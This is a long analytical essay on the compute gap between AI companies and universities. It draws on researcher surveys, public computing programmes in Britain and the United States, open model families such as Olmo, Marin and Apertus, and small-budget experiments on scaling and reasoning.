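Researchers at companies with a great deal of compute don't always get much of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes how Google's researchers compete for chips with its cloud customers, its search engine and the team that trains Gemini, its main AI model. Andrew Dai, who worked in Google's AI laboratory, had noticed that Gemini couldn't tell from a photograph who was winning a board game. He decided he would never get enough compute at Google to work on this, and left to found a start-up. According to Dai, Google paused some research projects for about three months in 2024 because of a large training run, and some people abandoned theirs.

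Before 2023, researchers at Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, received credits to buy chips on an internal market. Some pooled their credits and used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Now, Dai says, people who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next version of Gemini.

Most of these accounts come from people who left to start companies and have a reason to describe Google as frustrating. Google says it has a rigorous process for giving compute to its top priorities, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has acknowledged that the company is short of compute. The accounts are also consistent with the NeurIPS figures, in which most company teams had no better hardware than the best-equipped academics.

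The spending ratio is the right measure for anyone who wants to build a frontier model, but someone with an unfashionable idea needs compute they can use as they like. A well-funded professor may have more of that than a Google employee whose project is a low priority. The professor can also publish without asking a company for permission.

### Whether science has lost anything

A university that stops training large models may lose little if its researchers are good at something else, but counting models makes each one it doesn't build look like a loss. In semiconductors, a university group invented the FinFET, though anyone counting chip factories would conclude that universities had left the field decades ago.

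Thompson thinks AI differs from fields where the work divides easily. In pharmaceuticals, he told Eastwood, universities can look for drug targets at a reasonable cost while companies pay for clinical trials. Work on an AI model can't be divided this way, because new functions have to build on the whole existing model. This is a serious objection to research on closed models, but a much weaker one to research on open-weight models, which give academics the whole model to build on.

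Counting papers doesn't settle the matter either. Miserocchi and colleagues found that after researchers joined one of the six companies, they published fewer papers overall but more AI papers in the most cited tenth. They also published fewer highly cited papers in other areas of computer science. If citations measure value, the public may have gained in AI and lost elsewhere. But citations are a doubtful measure when industry-funded papers mostly cite one another. Earlier studies that Miserocchi and colleagues mention also suggest that academics' AI papers are more often novel, while those from industry get more citations.

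Independence is even harder to count. Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, written by researchers from universities and Google. One of the Google researchers reportedly lost her job because of it. Tenured professors can publish such criticism at much less risk, but a count of papers gives it no more weight than a small improvement on a benchmark.

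## Surveys of researchers and reviews of public computing programmes

By 2022 universities had almost stopped training large models, but the number of models trained doesn't measure how many academics wanted to train one. In June of that year, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI researchers in the United States what was limiting their work. It published the answers in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*.

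Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) describe in *Resource Democratization* how they collected the email addresses of about 27,000 people at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. They added nearly 3,900 people in industry, found through LinkedIn, because company researchers publish less. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. They give no response rate, but if they wrote to everyone on the list, it was about 1.7 per cent. Of those who completed the survey, 67 per cent worked at universities and 29 per cent in industry.

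A rate that low could allow considerable bias, though it is hard to say in which direction. People who are short of compute are probably keener to fill in a questionnaire about it, but employees of the leading companies may not be free to answer one. CSET also circulated the questionnaire through its own networks and got 47 more responses. *Compute Survey 2022*, CSET's page of supporting material, reports that these did not change the core results.

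### Talent before compute

Ninety per cent of respondents rated knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. These ratings are weak evidence of shortages, since no project succeeds without skill. A question about what respondents would spend money on first if their project's budget doubled comes closer to identifying the bottleneck. About half would have hired researchers or programmers, about a fifth would have bought compute, and a similar share would have collected or cleaned data.

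Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects for lack of people or data more often than for lack of compute. Over the previous two years, 43 per cent had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. Compute shortages were therefore common, and they usually made projects smaller instead of ending them.

Academics had spent less than researchers at companies on the compute for their most demanding project, but Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of GPU-hours. Academics' reported spending was lower partly because 82 per cent of them used machines their institution already owned, and some of those academics would have put the cost at zero.

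The survey measured compute in GPU-hours, so an hour on a gaming card counted the same as an hour on a data-centre chip that does several times as much work. The answer bands were also broad. One ran from 50,001 to 500,000 GPU-hours, and the top band covered everything above that. A modern GPU would need roughly 500,000 hours to pre-train the 8-billion-parameter model in the Swahili project, and a training run several hundred times larger would have gone into the same top band. So few people chose the top two bands that Gelles and colleagues merged them for part of their analysis. The survey therefore compares ordinary academics with ordinary company researchers, and it can't measure how much more compute a frontier training run uses.

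Academics said more often than company researchers that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, but they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their contribution over the next decade. Most academics also told CSET that compute was not a major factor in whether they might leave for industry. This is some evidence on why people move, which employment records can't provide, but it comes only from academics who had stayed, because a professor who had already left for Google to get more GPUs would have counted as an industry researcher.

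### Why the answers surprised people

In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita said they had expected compute to rank first among researchers' constraints. They suggest it didn't because academics with little compute had already settled into subfields and projects that don't need much. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things" and thought there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects.

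This explanation is convincing, but it weakens the conclusion that compute matters less than people think, because a researcher who has already chosen a topic to suit four GPUs will rarely reject a project for lack of a thousand. In the survey, people who used more compute also worried more about getting enough, and academics who used a great deal of it worried most.

The definition of an AI researcher was also broad, covering anyone who built, developed, studied or maintained AI systems at least some of the time. Similar numbers worked on computer vision (151) and language (143), and 72 worked on robotics, where a shortage of robots or engineers can easily matter more than a shortage of GPUs. Micah Musser, the lead author of CSET's report, argued in The Hill that policy should serve the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models".

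That was a fair description in June 2022. ChatGPT came out five months later, and the anomaly became common in much of the field. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, searched the papers accepted at eight leading conferences for work on foundation models, the large pre-trained models that others adapt. Such work made up 2 per cent of the papers in 2022, 10 per cent in 2023 and 35 per cent in 2024. Several of the conferences specialise in language, so the share across all of AI was probably lower. Even so, many academics who didn't need a large model when CSET surveyed them must have been working with one two years later.

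### Later surveys and older interviews

Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors of foundation-model papers, mostly academics. Most had used one to eight GPUs, and about half or more of the projects had needed at most four. The typical project had four contributors and took four months. Academics elsewhere seem to have had similar resources. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), which surveyed academics that year, found that the typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time.

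In the published papers, universities and companies used similar numbers of GPUs, which agrees with the Georgetown result. Among accepted papers that gave a figure, the median was four GPUs and the mean was 46, because a few projects used a very large number. When Hao and colleagues measured computing power instead of counting chips, however, companies dominated the upper end.

Only 13 per cent of the papers were about pre-training, and those used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Nearly half were about inference. Here too, academics took up research on large models by choosing the parts they could study on a small server, much as the three doctoral students in the Swahili project did.

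These later surveys confirm that most researchers, in companies as well as universities, work with modest hardware. They concentrated on hardware, so they don't show whether researchers still rank talent above compute, and nobody seems to have repeated CSET's comparison on a similar scale since ChatGPT's release. My guess is that compute now ranks higher than it did.

Interviews can cover some of what an eight-minute questionnaire misses. Work's interviews in the summer of 2016 lasted about half an hour each and covered why researchers had stayed in academia or left. Most of the 12 interviewees agreed to take part only if their employers stayed anonymous too. One compared the enthusiasm for neural networks to finding a hammer in the toolbox and hitting everything with it, although most things are not nails. In 2023 Sireesh Gururaja and colleagues published an oral history of language research,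 for which they interviewed 26 people. They also described recurring cycles in their field, but saw no precedent for some of the recent changes in software and the use of benchmarks.

Work's account of the 1960s shows how a shortage of computing power can stay hidden for decades when the researchers it affects move to other topics. Neural networks had reached the limits of the computers of the time, and by the end of the decade most computer scientists had dropped them for symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. A 1975 survey of AI researchers would probably have found little demand for the computing power that neural networks needed, because hardly anyone was working on them.

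### Britain's AI Research Resource

If a shortage of compute holds academics back, giving them more should let them do research they could not do before. Britain has tried this with the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which began with £250 million and two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and the smaller Dawn at Cambridge. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises several reviews the government published that November.

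London Economics, a consultancy, evaluated the programme's first phase and judged it a success. It found that the machines were up and running remarkably quickly for a government project. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. The vast majority of users said the benefits outweighed the trouble of getting access, and about two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

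People who have just used a supercomputer for free are unlikely to say it was of no use, so we can't tell from these answers how much the machines added. A better test would compare projects that narrowly won time with those that narrowly missed it, much as Miserocchi and colleagues compared accepted and rejected papers with similar scores. That may be difficult for the first phase, because the machines had enough capacity to meet demand. A companion report estimates that public spending on AI compute returns six pounds for every pound spent, but this figure covers the economic benefits of Britain's compute investments in general. It doesn't measure whether academics got closer to the frontier.

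Demand has since begun to catch up with capacity, as it eventually did at the American supercomputer centres of the 1980s. The new demand comes largely from companies. The government's Sovereign AI fund offers start-ups time on the same machines, and Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs and could supply at most 48 million GPU-hours a year. Applicants may well ask for more than they need because they don't pay for the time. But university researchers now wait alongside start-ups for time on these machines, and the fund responded to the applications by doubling the start-ups' allocation.

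Estimates of national demand are much less reliable. The consultancy Technopolis puts current British demand at 33 to 40 billion hours a year on Nvidia's H100 chip, and expects 1.1 trillion by 2031. Meeting current demand alone would take around 4 million H100s running day and night. According to Salmon, Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of demand. That would be at least 5 billion hours, or about a hundred times what Isambard-AI can deliver. These figures can't all describe the same thing. They may mix a share of users with a share of hours, and I would not use them to decide how large a public machine should be.

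The government has promised more than £1 billion to expand AIRR to 20 times its 2025 size by 2030. Some respondents to the Georgetown survey doubted that a public computer would stay up to date, and Britain's recent experience supports that doubt. On the list of the world's fastest supercomputers, Isambard-AI fell from 11th place to 15th between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. The list leaves out many of the companies' largest clusters.

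### The American pilot

Since January 2024, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States has matched researchers with existing public machines and with services from companies. The companies include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI (GovExec, 2026). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the pilot had helped roughly 900 research groups and teachers, with some in every state.

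NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes some of the projects. One group is using 134 million captioned pictures to train a model to recognise insects, weeds and plant diseases. Another is automating the planning of a kind of radiation treatment for cervical cancer. Both projects are useful, but a company competing to build the best chatbot would probably ignore them, and neither group has to train a frontier model.

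The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but the NSF decided to make it permanent. In September it awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre that will run the programme and train its users. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will lead it with a partner centre in Texas. The award can't pay for research or for buying infrastructure, according to GrantExec's summary of the call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

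That comes to $7 million a year for administration. The proposals that Gelles and colleagues discuss would have put $2.25 billion into a national resource. Congress had not yet authorised a full-scale version when the NSF asked for bids in September 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. The United States therefore has a permanent office to allocate compute but no comparable commitment to buy it, and researchers depend on what other public programmes and companies contribute.

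Gelles and colleagues warn that extra compute may go mainly to people who already use a lot of it and know how to apply for more. Some evidence supports this. Between 2014 and 2023, before the pilot began, about 71 per cent of the users of American national computing resources were researchers at the most research-intensive universities, and they used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. However, these universities also employ a large share of the country's researchers, so the figures don't prove that researchers elsewhere had trouble getting access.

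Many researchers would prefer money to compute. When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government could usefully provide, 325 people chose grants and 268 chose compute. Money can pay for a programmer, a dataset or a GPU, and it doesn't go out of date. But grants are hard to get. Allen and Taufer report that the NSF funded 19 per cent of proposals in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 26 per cent the year before.

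### The machines side by side

The State of AI Report's *Compute Index* gives GPU counts for public and private machines up to October 2026. The chips differ, so the table converts the counts into H100 equivalents. The GH200 chips in most of the public machines do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, and the newer chips in the Bavarian cluster and in Colossus 2 do about two and a half times as much. The last column shows how long each whole machine would need for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, if each H100 equivalent sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as in the Swahili project.

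| Machine | GPUs | In H100s | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Swahili group's server | 8 | 8 | 5,000 years |
| DeltaAI, University of Illinois | 608 | 608 | 65 years |
| BavariaAI, Germany (announced) | 1,024 | 2,600 | 15 years |
| Shaheen III, King Abdullah University, Saudi Arabia | 2,800 | 2,800 | 14 years |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 5,448 | 7 years |
| JUPITER, Germany, for a European programme | 23,536 | 23,536 | 20 months |
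| Colossus 2, xAI | 550,000 | 1.4 million | 11 days |

The figure for Colossus 2 comes from a post by Elon Musk, who runs the company. The company's June 2026 prospectus had reported 220,000 GPUs in operation, and even that number would make Colossus 2 about 100 times as powerful as Isambard-AI. By Musk's figure, it is about 250 times as powerful as Isambard-AI and nearly 60 times as powerful as JUPITER.

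A single academic project never gets a whole public machine. If the 414 British university projects had all run at once and shared Isambard-AI equally, each would have had 13 GPUs. In practice projects take turns, and one that needs several hundred GPUs for a week can apply for them. Researchers share the universities' own clusters in the same way on a smaller scale. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on an NSF workshop, describes researchers who develop methods on their laboratory's machines, scale them up on a campus cluster, and often wait a long time for their turn. Some use a company's cluster through a joint project or a student's internship, but they can't always publish the results.

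Even a temporary share of a large machine can change which questions a group can study. To answer their question about pre-training text, the students in the Swahili project would need to pre-train two models with 8 billion parameters each. That would take about 14 years on their own server, but a tenth of Isambard-AI could do it in 11 weeks.

### A higher floor and a growing ratio

Public machines can shorten the affordability wait. When a group moves from 8 GPUs to 800, its spending ratio falls by a factor of 100, counting the value of the free compute as part of its budget. With frontier spending growing 3.5 times a year and the lowest estimate of algorithmic efficiency, the group's wait falls by 3.2 years and its lag by 1.7 years.

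This gain happens only once. The lag then grows by almost six months a year, as before, so in less than four years the group is as far behind as when it started.

No announced plan would expand public compute fast enough to stop the gap from widening. Britain's plan to expand AIRR twentyfold in five years means growth of 1.8 times a year, while the compute used for frontier training has been growing about 5 times a year. If both rates held until 2030, the ratio between a frontier training run and AIRR would grow more than 150-fold. If frontier growth slowed to 2.5 times a year, the ratio would still grow fivefold. At 20 times the present size of Isambard-AI, the British programme would have the equivalent of about 109,000 H100s in 2030, less than a tenth of what Musk claimed for Colossus 2 in September 2026. The £1 billion set aside for the expansion would have covered about 12 days of Anthropic's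 spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

European plans are larger. The European Commission's AI Factories would add as many as 25,000 H100 equivalents to existing supercomputers, and its proposed AI Gigafactories would have at least 100,000 each, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025). A Gigafactory could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months if one project had the whole site. But Grok 4 came out in 2025, and Europe would still have to build the Gigafactory.

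University budgets won't make up the difference either. Allen and Taufer cite a survey of computing departments that award doctorates in the United States. In the latest year, research spending at the 90th percentile rose 60 per cent, from $28.5 million to $45.5 million. Even if a department's compute budget grew that fast every year, it would fall further behind frontier spending. Spending at the 25th percentile hardly rose, so the gap between departments is widening too.

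Public programmes therefore raise the minimum computing power available to academics, but they don't narrow the spending ratio between industry and universities for long. For much of academic research, that minimum matters more than the ratio. Comparing two ways of training a medium-sized model, for example, takes a few hundred GPUs for a few weeks, regardless of how many the largest companies own. The programmes don't help much with questions that arise only in the largest models, and on present plans they will help less with those each year.

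### Changing the competition

Conferences could also reduce the advantage that compute brings. One respondent to the Georgetown survey complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the researchers lacked the compute to run more. *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes benchmark tracks for methods that use little compute, compulsory comparisons with a lightweight method, and standard reporting of compute and energy use. It also disputes the common view that cheaper hardware or occasional cloud credits will solve the problem on their own. The growth rates support its position on hardware, since cheaper chips help companies as well.

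A low-compute track that limits only the training compute per entry could still favour teams with more compute. If the limit were eight GPU-hours, a professor with one server could enter on the same terms as Google, but Google could first try a thousand versions of its method and enter only the best one. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover the whole search, and the organisers would have to find out how much compute each team had used.

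At present they would have little information to work with. Hao and colleagues found that only about one foundation-model paper in six states how many GPUs it used. For 140 papers, they could compare the published number with what the first author told them, and in 46 per cent of cases the team had used more GPUs than it had reported. Some teams had not counted experiments that were left out of the final version. Limits on compute would have little effect without the reporting rules, which are also the easiest part of the proposal to introduce. Conferences that already require hardware details tend to receive them more often.

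A separate track would also need prestige. If hiring committees valued it less than the main track, students would still want to compete in the main one. A winning method would influence the companies only if it also worked at a larger scale, which the organisers could check by rerunning the best few entries on a public supercomputer.

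## Experiments on academic budgets

A group that can't get more compute can often get more out of the GPUs it has. *$100K or 100 Days*, by Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University, measured how much more and also surveyed academics. Most of the 50 respondents relied on machines their institution owned, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting. Owning is cheaper in the long run. A server with eight A100s, Nvidia's main data-centre chip before the H100, cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. But 41 per cent of respondents could not run one job across several servers, which limited them to models that fitted on one server. Seventeen per cent said they pre-trained models with fewer than a billion parameters.

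### Eighteen days on four GPUs

During training, a GPU has to hold the model's parameters, several other numbers for each parameter, and the intermediate results of the current calculation. When these don't fit, the program can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, divide the parameters among the GPUs, or move some of them to the server's ordinary memory. Each of these takes extra time, but the freed memory lets the GPU process more text at once. This sometimes saves more time than was lost, though it is hard to predict when.

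Khandelwal and colleagues therefore tried up to 22 combinations of these techniques for each pairing of model and hardware. They found the largest batch of text that would fit in memory, timed a few training steps, and used those timings to estimate how long the full run would take.

One of the models was Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model that its developers had trained on 64 GPUs in three days, or 192 GPU-days. Training it on four A100s would take 41 days with ordinary settings, but 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, with the best combination of settings. The search for these settings takes a few hours and is worthwhile, because the best combination was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median one.

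The 18 days is an estimate from timed steps that used random numbers in place of text, and nobody did the full run to check it. A real run would take somewhat longer, especially if the server crashed.

Newer chips help, though less than their specifications suggest. An H100 can do about three times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an A100, but four H100s would still need 8 days. They are also more expensive, so the cost of one run, with the price of the machine spread over five years, fell only from $800 to $600. Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation of 2026 roughly quadruples the peak speed. If training benefits to the same degree as before, the run would take about three days on four of the new chips, but it would be cheaper only if their price rose by a smaller factor than their speed.

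Even at their full rated speed, four A100s would perform less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in 18 days, about 1/250,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Runs this small are most useful for finding out why a method works. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that matches pictures with text. Researchers credited much of its success to its training objective, and it took about three years for controlled experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought. If more groups had been able to pre-train small models, they might have found this out sooner.

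### Three fully open families

Open-weight models usually come without their training data. A few groups also publish the data, the code, and copies of the model saved during training, so that outsiders can trace what the model does back to its data. The best-known families of this kind are Olmo, Marin and Apertus.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The largest has 32 billion parameters. Training and testing it took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. By the six-FLOP rule, pre-training took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1/450 of Grok 4's compute. The cost estimate excludes the smaller models on which Ai2 developed the recipe. It also excludes generating synthetic training text, which took another 4.9 million GPU-hours on the American government's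 Frontier supercomputer, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). Frontier's chips are too different from H100s to add the hours together, but generating this text was clearly a large part of the total cost.

Apertus comes from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its first version, released in September 2025, has up to 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. Those figures imply 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, nearly six times as much as Olmo and about 1/80 of Grok 4. At the GPU speed assumed for the Swahili project, this would take more than 4 million GPU-hours, worth about $9 million at Ai2's price. The supercomputing centre granted the project time on its own machine, Alps, according to *Apertus* (2025).

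The Marin project began at Stanford. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how a small team trained a model with 32 billion parameters on Google's AI chips. To keep costs down, the project uses chip time that Google can take back at short notice (Kilaru and Hall, *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, 2025). In 2026 it completed a training run of 10²³ FLOP, about 1/5,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

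The table gives Ai2's test results for the three models before post-training, with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 for comparison. Higher is better.

| Test | Olmo 3 32B | Marin 32B | Apertus 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 49.3 | 39.7 | 64.7 |
| Programming | 39.7 | 30.8 | 23.3 | 48.3 |
| Science, multiple choice | 74.5 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 82.2 |
| MMLU Pro (harder general questions) | 49.7 | 48.1 | 39.6 | 61.1 |

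Ai2 used the tests in the top three rows while developing Olmo, which probably inflated its scores on them. On MMLU Pro, which Ai2 did not use until it had finished developing Olmo, Olmo leads Marin by less than two points.

Apertus did worst on every test despite using far more compute than Olmo. Its developers excluded restrictively licensed text and pages from websites whose owners had asked not to be crawled, even pages collected before the request. They also trained it on many languages, but these tests are mostly in English. The choice of data seems to have mattered more for Apertus than the amount of compute.

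Ai2 compared Olmo only with other open models, but results on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, allow a rough comparison with the frontier. The December 2025 version of Olmo that reasons step by step scored 78.1 per cent, while Apertus scored 0.1 per cent in Ai2's test. OpenAI had reported 94.6 per cent for GPT-5 that August, though under its own test conditions. Contest mathematics favours Olmo, which beat Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on this test but trailed it by ten points on graduate-level science questions.

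Both families have newer versions. Ai2 (2026) reports that Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with a changed architecture, matches Olmo 3 on a general-knowledge test after training on 49 per cent fewer tokens. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) added image and audio understanding to *Apertus 1.5*, along with an optional step-by-step reasoning mode that raised the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. They trained that model on 4 trillion more tokens, which would take about 200,000 GPU-hours at the speed they report. They acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones.

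Apertus has the best claim to be academic. All 23 members of the core team for version 1.5 work at ETH Zurich or EPFL, and a public body supplied the machine. But *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) credits engineers from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE with essential technical help on the first version.

Marin has academic leadership but depends on Google's hardware. Its creator, Percy Liang, is a Stanford professor who has co-founded two companies, according to the notice for his 2026 talk *Marin*. Ai2 works with several universities, and many of Olmo's researchers have posts at them, but it employs its own engineers and doesn't have to get students through a doctorate. It also has $152 million over five years for open models, with $75 million from the National Science Foundation and $77 million in money and infrastructure from Nvidia, according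 to Jon Peddie Research. None of these projects is comparable to a small lab run by one professor.

### Testing small, training large

Small groups could still influence the largest models if methods that save compute on a small model also save it on a large one. Saphra and colleagues say they usually do. The open model families offer some support, since their developers also had to test ideas on models much smaller than the final one. Ai2 developed its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to 32 billion. Marin reused most of its 8-billion-parameter recipe at 32 billion, and it mostly worked. But the larger model's loss became unstable after about 70,000 training steps, and the team had to change the recipe during the run.

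Very small models also do no better than chance on many tests, so their scores on those tests can't show which of two ways of choosing training data is better. Ettinger and colleagues instead measure how much probability a model gives to the correct answer. A model that raises this probability from 1 to 3 per cent has improved, even though it still gets the question wrong.

Checking that a choice holds for larger models can take much more compute than making it with small ones. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data from different sources, used about 6,600 GPU-hours on 7,168 models of 30 to 100 million parameters and about 25,000 on 44 models of 1 and 4 billion. The whole project, including the third of its compute that went to preliminary work and failed jobs, used about 51,000 GPU-hours, which would take a group with eight GPUs nine months.

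*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to Saphra and colleagues. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They considered whether some methods save proportionally more compute at large scale, and concluded that the effect was negligible.

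Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing one improvement at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much more training compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network language researchers used before transformers. Even with generous estimates for things they didn't test, such as better data, the total gain at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

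Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If this trend continues up to the training budgets of 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data cut it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress they could explain. By contrast, the changes to the transformer since 2017 that they tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

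Saphra and colleagues are therefore right about most methods, but the few that produced most of the gain worked far better at large scale. A student who tests a new activation function (a small component of a network) on a single GPU can reasonably expect the saving in compute to hold in a large model, though it will probably be modest. The same test could easily lead the student to underrate a new architecture as important as the transformer, because its advantage would be much smaller at that scale.

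This evidence comes from small experiments too. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 is an extrapolation that is unlikely to be tested, since that would mean training a very large LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two large changes still dominated when they varied the difference in scaling by 25 per cent either way, but they acknowledge that more careful tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better.

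### When cost curves cross

Suppose each step up in quality takes ten times as much compute with method A and five times as much with method B, but B needs more compute to start with. The table gives the compute in GPU-hours.

| Quality level | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 12,500 |

On a graph with a logarithmic scale for compute, each method is a straight line, and the lines cross at level 3. A student limited to 20 GPU-hours would find that A reaches level 2 with half the compute, and publish A as the more efficient method. A company that adopted A to reach level 6 would use eight times as much compute as necessary.

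In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was already ahead at the smallest size, so the lines spread apart without crossing. The researchers suggest that some methods may do worse than existing ones on small models but better on large ones. Academics would tend to discard such methods, and companies would find them only if they were willing to spend heavily on methods that had looked bad on small models.

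The remedy is to test at several sizes and compare the slopes. The student could notice that going from level 1 to level 2 multiplies A's cost by ten and B's by five, and predict the crossing without running the larger test. This works only if the lines stay straight. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a public prediction of this kind. The Marin team announced an expected loss of 2.252 before the run, and the actual loss was lower. Announcing the figure in advance matters because almost any trend looks convincing once the result is known.

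Methods like B don't necessarily lengthen the affordability wait. A group that wants to match today's frontier model has to compare costs at that model's level, where B saves most. But they do give whoever has the most compute an immediate advantage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with the formula

- capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is now the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Take a small developer with T = 10 and a large one with T = 100. If A rises from 10 to 100, the small developer's capability stays at 100, while the large one's rises from 1,000 to 10,000.

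*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for the finding by Gundlach and colleagues. Developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up and looked for such methods. If so, a determined search for methods that suit small budgets might find more than past progress suggests, and academics would have good reason to try it.

### Cheap reasoning

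In early 2025, academics seemed to have found a cheap way to train a reasoning model. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 hard questions with worked solutions written by Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, about seven GPU-hours, or $14 at Ai2's price. With an added technique that made it reason for longer, the model solved 17 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, while the original Qwen model solved 8. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first commercial reasoning models, had scored about 45 per cent, or 13 to 14 problems.

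The $14 excludes the cost of failed attempts, of using Gemini and, above all, of training Qwen. Pre-training Olmo 3, which has the same number of parameters as Qwen, took about 1.05 million GPU-hours, or 150,000 times as many as the experiment. The experiment is still valuable because it suggests that the pre-trained model already had most of the ability, and that a few worked examples were enough to bring it out.

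The size of the new model's lead over o1-preview is less certain, because the test had only 30 problems. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem would solve between 13 and 17 of them about two-thirds of the time, a range of 13 percentage points. Real models vary somewhat less, because they nearly always solve the easy problems and nearly always fail the hardest.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) re-evaluated published reasoning models under standard conditions. Changing only the random seed, which controls the randomness in a model's answers, moved scores by several points. The wording of the prompt and even the hardware also affected scores. Many of the gains claimed for reinforcement learning on small models shrank or fell within the noise. Gains from fine-tuning on worked solutions, as in *s1*, held up better.

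Repeating a test is cheap, so an academic group can avoid this mistake. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found a problem that is harder to detect. When they used reinforcement learning with random rewards on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, its score on a standard test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little or nothing for Meta's Llama models or for an earlier Olmo model.

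A group that had worked only with Qwen could therefore have invented a useless reward, seen a large gain and published the result in good faith. Shao and colleagues think the training strengthened Qwen's existing habit of working through problems in code, which works well for Qwen. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the later stages of a model's pre-training might have included the test questions. They also cite work in which correcting the prompt format helped more than reinforcement learning did.

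Researchers could run these experiments because Qwen's weights are free, but outsiders can't settle which explanation is right because Alibaba has not published the training data. Repeating an experiment on models from two or three developers would catch many of these errors and costs little compared with pre-training. To find the cause, researchers need a model whose training data they can search. Ai2 released a version of Olmo 3 for this purpose, along with practice problems that exclude anything found in the model's earlier training data.

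The supply of such models depends on very few organisations. Ai2's chief executive and chief operating officer both left in 2026, although GeekWire reported that the five-year grant was unaffected. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, has also left. He writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the team had a narrow opportunity to build Olmo 3's larger model and managed to use it, but that he never got another big post-training project started there. Ai2's announcements from August to November 2026 include software for training larger models, but no successor to Olmo 3.

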